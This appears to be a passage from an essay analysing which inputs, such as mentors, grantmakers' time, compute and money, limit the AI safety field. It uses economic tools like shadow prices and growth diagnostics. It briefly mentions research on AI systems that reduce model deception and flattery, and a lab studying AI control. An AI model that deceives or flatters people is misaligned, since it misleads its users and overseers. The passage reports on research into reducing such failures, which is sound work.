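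Mercer-Blackman made perhaps the most practical complaint on the Asian Development Bank's blog, writing that the method seldom produces priorities because almost any problem, from bad roads to poor governance, can be made to look like a major constraint in some context. Rodrik answers that having many problems makes ranking them more important. He accepts that nobody can be sure of a diagnosis, but thinks the method improves the argument because anyone who recommends a reform has to name the constraint it would loosen and give evidence for it. In *Diagnostics before Prescription* (Rodrik, 2010), he claims only that the evidence can often reduce a long list of possible constraints to a short one.

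The method is better at identifying existing obstacles than at predicting later ones, according to guidance on financing development (INFF, 2020). This is a further difficulty in AI safety, because the field is growing so fast that a funder that pays to train mentors has to guess what will be scarce when the training ends.

### What the tests show for each input

The table applies the four tests to AI safety. Most entries in the first two columns come from the evidence on wages, surveys, hiring and grants in earlier sections.

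| Input | Is it worth much more than it costs? | Does output move with it? | Are people working around a shortage? | Does work that needs little of it do best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors | Probably: employers keep raising offers and still can't hire enough | Losing professors harmed young scientists in Germany; no test in AI safety | Yes: employers want staff who need little supervision, and funders recruit from AI companies | Unclear: fellowships need many mentors but have multiplied |
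| Juniors | Not for most applicants, after the cost of supervision | Unknown: headcount has grown, but nobody has measured the effect | Little sign: employers turn many away | No sign |
| Compute | Probably not, for groups that can buy it at the market price | Unknown | Yes, mostly by buying more | Perhaps: non-technical work has grown faster |
| Money | Less at the largest funder than at some grantees | Grants and headcount rose; the effect on research is unknown | Some: organisations look for more donors | No: small projects lost a major funder |
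| Grantmakers' time | Yes, by Coefficient's account | Grants rose as a team grew; the effect on research is unknown | Yes: larger grants, fewer approvals and part-time evaluators | Yes: large grants have grown fastest |

The second column is the weakest because nobody has measured how the field's research changes when one of these inputs changes. The diagnosis therefore depends heavily on the last two tests.

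### Founders, mentors and grantmakers

Coefficient Giving believes many people, especially staff at leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects, and Project Tailwind is its attempt to reach them. Hiring experienced people from companies is much faster than training new ones, so Project Tailwind is the kind of workaround the third test is meant to detect.

How much the field gains depends on what the founder did before. A founder who built commercial products adds a senior person to the field, whereas one who led a company's safety team was already in it, although they may achieve more outside the company. Each new organisation also needs people to supervise its staff. Founders who bring colleagues from the company ease the shortage of mentors, but those who recruit from existing non-profits only move the shortage to those organisations.

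The growth of fellowships is harder to reconcile with a shortage of mentors. More than 20 research fellowships now exist, and they all need supervisors, so by the fourth test they should have struggled. One possible explanation is that a fellow needs only a few hours of supervision a week for a few months, whereas a permanent employee may need it for years. A researcher could have time for a fellow but not for a new colleague. If so, the number of fellows should grow faster than the number of junior jobs. If junior jobs kept pace, the case for a mentor shortage would be much weaker.

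The fourth test gives more support to the claim that grantmakers' time is scarce. Large grants to familiar teams take much less staff time per dollar than small grants to strangers. More than half of all Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from the first eight or nine months of 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants, closed that August. If money had simply become plentiful, small grants should have grown too.

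Coefficient might prefer large grants even if it had plenty of staff, because it expects that AI may transform the world within a few years and wants strong organisations to expand before then. The closure of the smaller fund is better evidence that grantmakers' time is scarce, because its managers stopped when they found better uses for their time.

More of the tests point to mentors and grantmakers' time than to the other inputs, but the two limit different things. If the field gained ten grantmakers and no mentors, more money would reach organisations that compete for the same senior researchers. If it gained ten mentors and no grantmakers, organisations that already have grants could employ them immediately. This suggests that mentors are the tighter limit on technical research. Grantmakers may still be the better investment, because an organisation can train one more quickly than a mentor,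 and some would spend their time persuading senior people to leave companies. Nobody has published an estimate of what it costs to add either, so we don't yet know which one holds the field back more.

### Compute and who can get it

Groups with large grants can buy compute, so their access to it depends mainly on money. For example, Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab that studies how to control AI systems.

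Researchers without an employer or a grant have a different problem, because MATS and the UK's Alignment Project provide compute only to researchers they have selected. One idea discussed in 2026 was a shared fund for independent safety researchers. Its organisers would also work out whether the fund needed its own cluster. Somebody would have to judge who deserved the compute, so the scarce input for these researchers may again be grantmakers' time.

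If compute were the main constraint, work that needs little of it should have grown fastest. McAleese's estimates fit this pattern. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of people in technical work doubled, while the number in non-technical work grew fivefold. But non-technical work also needs fewer technical mentors and started from only about 100 people, and governments were taking more interest in AI. The comparison therefore can't separate a shortage of compute from these other causes.

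A better version would compare, within technical research, projects that only query existing models with projects that train large ones. There seem to be no published figures for this. Coefficient's very large grant to the new alignment organisation Resolution is a small reason to doubt that compute prevents technical groups from growing. However, a grant shows what a funder expects a group to do, and Resolution has had little time to produce results.

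### Are generalists the binding constraint?

In spring 2026 some people who run AI safety training programmes argued that the binding constraint was generalists, meaning people who can manage programmes, run organisations, recruit staff or start something new. In their experience, a research post attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research post often attracts five at most.

This shows that generalists are hard to find, but the first test is about how much they are worth. The proponents expected falling returns from additional researchers, yet said they were not making a strong claim about whether generalists have more impact. They would need to make that claim to show that generalists are the "binding" input in the comparative sense. There is also no published sign of employers bidding up generalists' pay the way METR has for technical staff. There are only plausible stories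 for the second test, such as the head of operations whose arrival lets an organisation hire several researchers.

The evidence on the third test is mixed. The same people were launching the Generator Residency, a programme for 15 to 30 generalists due to run from June to August 2026. They counted about seven fellowships for non-research work, with around 300 fellows a year, compared with 2,000 or more in research. If employers thought a lack of generalists was the tightest limit, we might expect them to have paid for more training. But they may have been slow to notice, since research offers clearer careers and higher status. Organisations can also hire accountants, lawyers and human resources staff from outside the field, so the shortage is mainly in jobs that require knowledge of AI safety.

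The result of the fourth test fits the claim, but it also fits another explanation. By the proponents' estimate, the field has a few hundred people in generalist roles and a few thousand researchers. A shortage of capable generalists would produce this ratio, but so would employers preferring to spend their money on research.

The category of generalists is also broad, covering grantmakers, founders, managers and communications staff, who can't easily do each other's jobs. Some of the evidence for a shortage of generalists is therefore evidence for a shortage of grantmakers specifically. The claim is plausible for managers and founders, but it has less support than the claim about mentors. The residency aimed to place most of its job-seeking participants in full-time posts within a year. If employers hire them quickly and the teams they join then grow faster than similar teams, the claim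 will be much stronger.

### Technical research, policy and advocacy

The shortage of mentors is clearest in technical research, where employers can describe juniors they would hire if someone had time to supervise them. In policy work, the empty fellowship places suggest that suitable entrants may be scarce as well as senior people, unless the places are empty because of poor selection.

The people who made the case for generalists also believe that the field already has more good policy ideas than governments and companies have the political will to adopt. If they are right, another policy researcher would add little, while someone who knows how to get a proposal through a legislature could add a lot. By the fourth test, report-writing should then be doing better than attempts to change the law. The auditing law that Illinois passed in July is one case against this, but a fair test would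 also count failed bills. Political will also differs from the other inputs because the field can't buy it and an accident could change it suddenly.

Advocacy may be short of money even while research organisations have plenty. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both found that legal risks and controversy make advocacy harder to fund. A donor who can pay for political work and doesn't mind controversy may therefore help an advocacy group more than a much larger fund that can't or won't pay for such work. These are only two cases, and neither shows how many good advocacy projects lack money. A lottery for extra money, like the one suggested for Coefficient's grantees, could test whether established advocacy groups are short of funds.

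## Where the production model does not fit research

AI safety researchers can't count their results or tell what each one is worth, as a driving school can with its lessons. The diagnosis above didn't account for this or for other differences between the two. Some of these differences only make shadow prices harder to estimate. Others can reverse the ranking of inputs or make one more unit of an input harmful.

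### No price and no agreed measure of output

Measuring a marginal product requires measuring output. AI safety research aims to reduce the risk of severe harm, but nobody can observe how much a given paper has reduced it. Someone with a new theory of flight can test it by building a machine that flies. But *How do we know that good research is good* points out that nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent AI, so calling a piece of alignment research good is a prediction that it will help. The most influential predictions come from leading researchers, who gained that status because others thought their work was good.

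Papers and citations are easier to count, but counting papers gives a trivial one the same weight as an important one and rewards researchers who split one result into several papers. It also leaves out unpublished work, such as a confidential test that persuades a company to delay a product. Citations give more weight to influential papers, but they take years to accumulate and favour popular topics. *Gender imbalances among top-cited scientists across scientific disciplines over time* notes evidence that people misuse and game citations. According to *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences* (2023), chance alone can produce very unequal citation counts. A paper with ten times the citations therefore isn't necessarily ten times as valuable. But the 2023 paper's conclusion that citations can't indicate quality goes too far, since chance may not be the main cause of the inequality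 in practice.

Expert ratings avoid some of these problems, but experts disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, colleagues who had scored the same pair agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussing the proposals in pairs did not raise overall agreement. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion, and 77% for the clearest cases, which Baig and colleagues kept for their benchmark. Many of the proposals may have been about equally good, which would explain part of the disagreement.

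Calculating a shadow price also requires knowing how much better one result is than another, which a ranking doesn't show. Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, asked six researchers to compare 15 very different pieces of research. The researchers ranked the pieces similarly, but the ratio between the values of the best and worst pieces was about 100,000 for one researcher and several trillion for another. One researcher's chain of comparisons implied that one piece was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he estimated 33 times.

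In a follow-up, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), six researchers valued nine grants from the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Most used two methods, and a person's two ranges for the same grant often did not overlap. After an hour's discussion, the ranges from different people mostly overlapped. Sempere considers this only weak evidence that the estimates were accurate, because the participants may have deferred to each other.

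These problems weaken every claim that an input is worth a particular sum, including the claims that mentors and grantmakers are worth more than they cost. They affect the ranking of inputs less, because a funder choosing between mentors and compute needs only the ratio of their effects, and an error that inflates both by the same proportion leaves that ratio unchanged. But most measures inflate one more than the other. Counting papers, for example, favours compute, which can quickly lead to more papers, over a mentor's advice about which question to study.

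Some research is also easier to judge. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that much empirical alignment work resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating, but that they can do little to evaluate conceptual work beyond thinking about it. One reader replied that experiments depend on conceptual work too, because someone has to establish that an experiment measures what it is meant to measure.

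### One more researcher could mean almost anything

In 1926 Alfred Lotka observed that a few authors write a large share of scientific papers. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013) confirms the pattern, although large collaborations account for many of the most prolific authors. *Inequality and cumulative advantage in science careers* (2014) measured inequality among researchers who publish in high-impact journals, using the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same amount and close to one when one person has almost everything. The coefficient averaged 0.48 for papers and 0.73 for citations. In one group of researchers who first published in *Nature*, *Science* or *PNAS* in the 1970s, the top 1% held 22% of the citations.

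If citations per researcher follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve) with a Gini coefficient of 0.73, the mean is 3.4 times the median, and only about one researcher in five reaches the mean. The value of one more researcher therefore depends on whether the newcomer is at the median, at the mean or outstanding. A claim that another junior researcher would add nothing may be true of a typical applicant but badly wrong about the best one a fellowship turned away.

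AI safety may be more or less unequal than this. *An investigation on the skewness patterns and fractal nature of research productivity* (2018) found that output was highly skewed among Italian professors, but the degree of skew varied greatly by field. Citations also exaggerate differences between individuals when teams share the credit. Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite* suggests that larger teams may help explain why citations have become more concentrated.

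One remedy is to weight people by their expected output, such as counting an experienced scientist as several students, but the weights are hard to justify. In the discussion of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, one reader looked for the source of a tenfold difference between scientists and PhD students and found that every ability setting in the model's files was equal to 1. Weights are especially uncertain for junior researchers, because differences grow over a career. According to *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026), researchers with longer careers differ more in how much they have published, most clearly in the natural sciences, engineering and health.

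Averages work better for programmes than for single hires, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. But under the same lognormal distribution, the average for a cohort of 120 fellows would still typically differ from its expected value by about 30%. Someone comparing two of a programme's cohorts could easily mistake this variation for the effect of better mentoring.

### Inputs that come whole

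Suppose a large experiment needs 10 units of compute and produces 30 units of output, while half an experiment produces nothing. A lab with 19 units can run one experiment and has nine units idle. One more unit would allow a second experiment and add 30 units of output, although the rule of complementary slackness implies that an extra unit is worth nothing when some are idle. The next nine units would add nothing. A linear programme that allowed fractions of an experiment would give every unit of compute a shadow price of 3, which is correct on average but not for any individual unit.

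A scarce input may also sit idle because some projects are indivisible. A fund with $100 million in the bank may be saving for an institute that costs $160 million. Such projects are large relative to the whole AI safety field. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution equals about 9% of what the field's listed funders expected to give in 2026.

Indivisible inputs can also change the whole plan. *Allocation of Resources in the Presence of Indivisibilities* (Bjørndal and Jörnsten, 2004) revisits an example by the economist Herbert Scarf. A large plant costs 53 to build and makes up to 16 units of a product at a cost of 3 each. A small plant costs 30 and makes up to 7 units at 2 each. The table shows the cheapest way to meet different levels of demand.

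| Units needed | Cheapest set of plants | Total cost | Extra cost of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 3 large, 1 small | 347 | 5 |
| 56 | 8 small | 352 | 10 |
| 57 | 1 large, 6 small | 362 | 3 |
| 58 | 1 large, 6 small | 365 | 10 |

If the plants are fixed, the price of the product is 3 at every level of demand in the table, but the true cost of planning for one more unit ranges from 3 to 10. Planning for 56 units instead of 55 means building none of the large plants. A research field that expects slightly more money might likewise need a different set of institutes, and adding one researcher to each existing institute wouldn't reveal this.

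Economists have tried to repair shadow prices for such cases since Gomory and Baumol (1960), in *Integer programming and pricing*. Their method could give a positive price to an input that was left over. Klevorick and Alcaly (1966), in *A Note on the Dual Prices of Integer Programs*, proposed a correction but showed that it might not be entirely satisfactory either. Scarf (1994), in *The Allocation of Resources in the Presence of Indivisibilities*, used quantities instead of prices to test whether a plan is the best one.

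Two simpler approaches may be enough for a funder. *A shadow price in integer programming for management decision* (1988) bases the price on average gains. A lab with 20 units of compute would value the next ten at 3 each, provided it could buy all ten. The other approach, which Bjørndal and Jörnsten build on, settles the large decisions first and then calculates prices for the rest. A funder would judge a proposed institute as a whole and use shadow prices only to decide how many juniors or processors it should have.

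### Shared ideas and missing directions

Two teams can't use the same hour of a mentor's time, but they can use the same result. To include this in the Cobb-Douglas function, let A stand for the field's stock of useful ideas:

Y = A × √(L × K)

Doubling researchers and compute doubles output even if the stock of ideas, A, stays the same. Doubling A as well quadruples output, so the field has increasing returns, the case Koopmans warned about. But a second team that makes the same discovery a week later adds almost nothing.

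If A fell by 90%, researchers and compute would each be worth a tenth as much, but their ranking would stay the same. A funder could correctly identify the best input to buy and still achieve very little, because the field lacked a promising direction.

*The Field of AI Alignment*, a widely discussed post from December 2024, argues that AI safety's real problem is that the field fills up over time with people working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. In its example, one newcomer studies how to extract a model's internal knowledge, correctly sees no way to make progress and changes topic. Another studies how AI systems could debate each other, produces some modest results and keeps getting funded. The post recommends recruiting people with roughly the ability and training of a physics postdoc, because in its author's experience they can see where to start on hard problems.

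Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly taking over technical execution, so the main limit on research is turning vague worries into precise questions and choosing which to pursue. He advises funders to stop paying for people who only carry out experiments. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* also disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up just because AI becomes more capable.

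One later reviewer of the 2024 post thought much of the work it criticised reflected sensible choices about which problems people can solve now. The reviewer also wrote that the post was wrong about MATS fellows' technical background, and that in many fields most work is poor but a few people do good work anyway. If so, low average quality doesn't show that a field lacks good directions. Another reviewer found much of the post insightful, but thought researchers with good judgement could also do great work by following their curiosity.

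A recent experiment suggests that ideas are easy to produce once somebody has defined the problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set AI systems to find training methods that reduce failures such as deception and flattery, which public benchmarks already measure. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, and starting the AI systems from a human idea did not improve their results. Only the AI systems could revise their methods after seeing scores, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. People chose the failures and the benchmarks, which is the part of the work that Africa considers scarce.

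The production model can accommodate much of this by treating the time of people who are good at setting directions as an input. But a shortage of good directions then looks much like a shortage of mentors, because in both cases juniors wait for guidance, senior posts stay open and funders see few strong proposals. The results of a senior hire could show which is scarce. If an experienced engineer joins from a company and soon has several juniors doing valuable work on an existing agenda, mentoring was scarce. If the new team is productive but its results are of little use, the field was short of good directions.

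### When more research could do harm

Some safety work may also speed up the development of dangerous AI. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, the forum user defun (2024) objected that at least two grants for testing AI agents had gone to professors who were developing agents themselves. One gave Princeton University $1,045,620 to build a benchmark. The funder's staff had acknowledged that better tests could attract investment or help developers improve their models, but they expected the benefits of a shared understanding of what AI systems can do to outweigh this risk.

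Suppose a benchmark reduces risk by 3 units because it warns governments, and raises it by 2 units because it helps developers. The net benefit is 1. Someone who thinks the help to developers raises risk by 4 units will get −1. Some of the researchers who valued the 2018 grants were unsure of the sign. They divided about 100 units of value among the nine grants, and one person's range for a single grant ran from −16 to 54.

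In a linear programme, an input's shadow price can't be negative, because the planner can leave extra units idle. A real organisation will put a new researcher to work, so if the available projects do more harm than good, hiring makes things worse. An input that greatly speeds up the work, such as compute, may then do the most damage.

A funder that chooses its projects can reject the harmful ones, and an input's value is then what it adds to the best of the remaining projects. This works only if the funder can recognise harmful projects and the people it supports don't later take their skills to an AI company's product team.

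Another defence is that companies would have done the work anyway. A method that stops a model from inventing facts makes it a better product, so the model's developer has a strong reason to look for one. A safety group that finds the method first may then speed up AI very little, but by the same reasoning it also improves safety very little.

### Results need somebody to use them

A safety technique reduces risk only if the organisations that build or regulate AI adopt it. As a simple approximation,

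risk reduction = chance of adoption × effect if adopted

Sempere made a rough estimate of this kind for GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance. One way the centre could influence events was through Allan Dafoe, who had taken a senior strategy job at DeepMind. Sempere guessed a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it in that case. Multiplying these gives about a 3% chance that all three would happen. In the other 97% of cases, the centre's work would achieve nothing through this route, however good it was.

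Low adoption cuts the value of mentors, juniors and compute by roughly the same proportion, so it can leave their ranking within technical research unchanged, but it does change how technical research compares with policy work. If developers are likely to ignore a technique, making it 10% better helps less than doubling the chance that they use it. Bentancour Garin argues that a field with strong papers but too few people to put ideas into practice will underperform.

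People in the field may give too little weight to government policy. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, respondents valued a 5% improvement in US AI policy about as much as giving $8.1 million to a good grantmaker. One reader called this extremely implausible, because the US government can bind all the leading AI companies. Another mostly agreed, but noted that the best AI think tanks were asking for only $2 million to $5 million. If grants of that size could noticeably improve national policy, the low valuation would make sense, because a good grantmaker could buy the improvement cheaply.

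The model can include adoption as another input, which the field obtains by paying for policy staff or placing researchers inside companies. Chen and colleagues, for instance, did their work in a fellowship run by Anthropic, which could use the results itself. But no budget guarantees adoption, because a new government or chief executive can reverse it. How much to spend on adoption also depends on how good the research is. According to *How do we know that good research is good*, optimists about existing research should put more effort into getting companies to use it, while pessimists should concentrate on pausing AI development.

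### Prices that expire before anyone can act

Funding for AI safety can double within a year, but training takes longer. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes first-hand attempts to train people for the hardest problems, which found no substitute for years of technical study. A shadow price calculated today may therefore be a poor guide to what a trainee will be worth when the training ends.

Suppose a mentor is worth $800,000 a year to the field and costs $400,000, as in the toy field, and training one takes three years. If the value falls by 30% a year, the mentor will be worth only $274,000 a year when training ends. This could happen if several funders saw the same shortage and each trained enough people to fill it. If the value instead rises by 30% a year, the mentor will be worth $1.76 million a year, and funders will regret not having trained more.

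AI makes it harder to forecast which skills will be scarce. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an automated one cost about $4 in computing. In March 2026, Africa expected that AI would not replace human judgement about research directions before September 2027. On the *TASTE* benchmark, the best model tested matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other researchers. But someone who starts a four-year PhD at the end of 2026 needs a forecast for 2031.

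Planners can respond by estimating a separate price for each year, as in the five-year version of the toy field. They can also use today's prices for decisions that are quick to reverse, such as renting compute for a few months. But uncertainty alone is no reason to stop training people. If a mentor's value is equally likely to fall to $274,000 or rise to $1.76 million, the average is about $1 million, which is more than a mentor is worth today.
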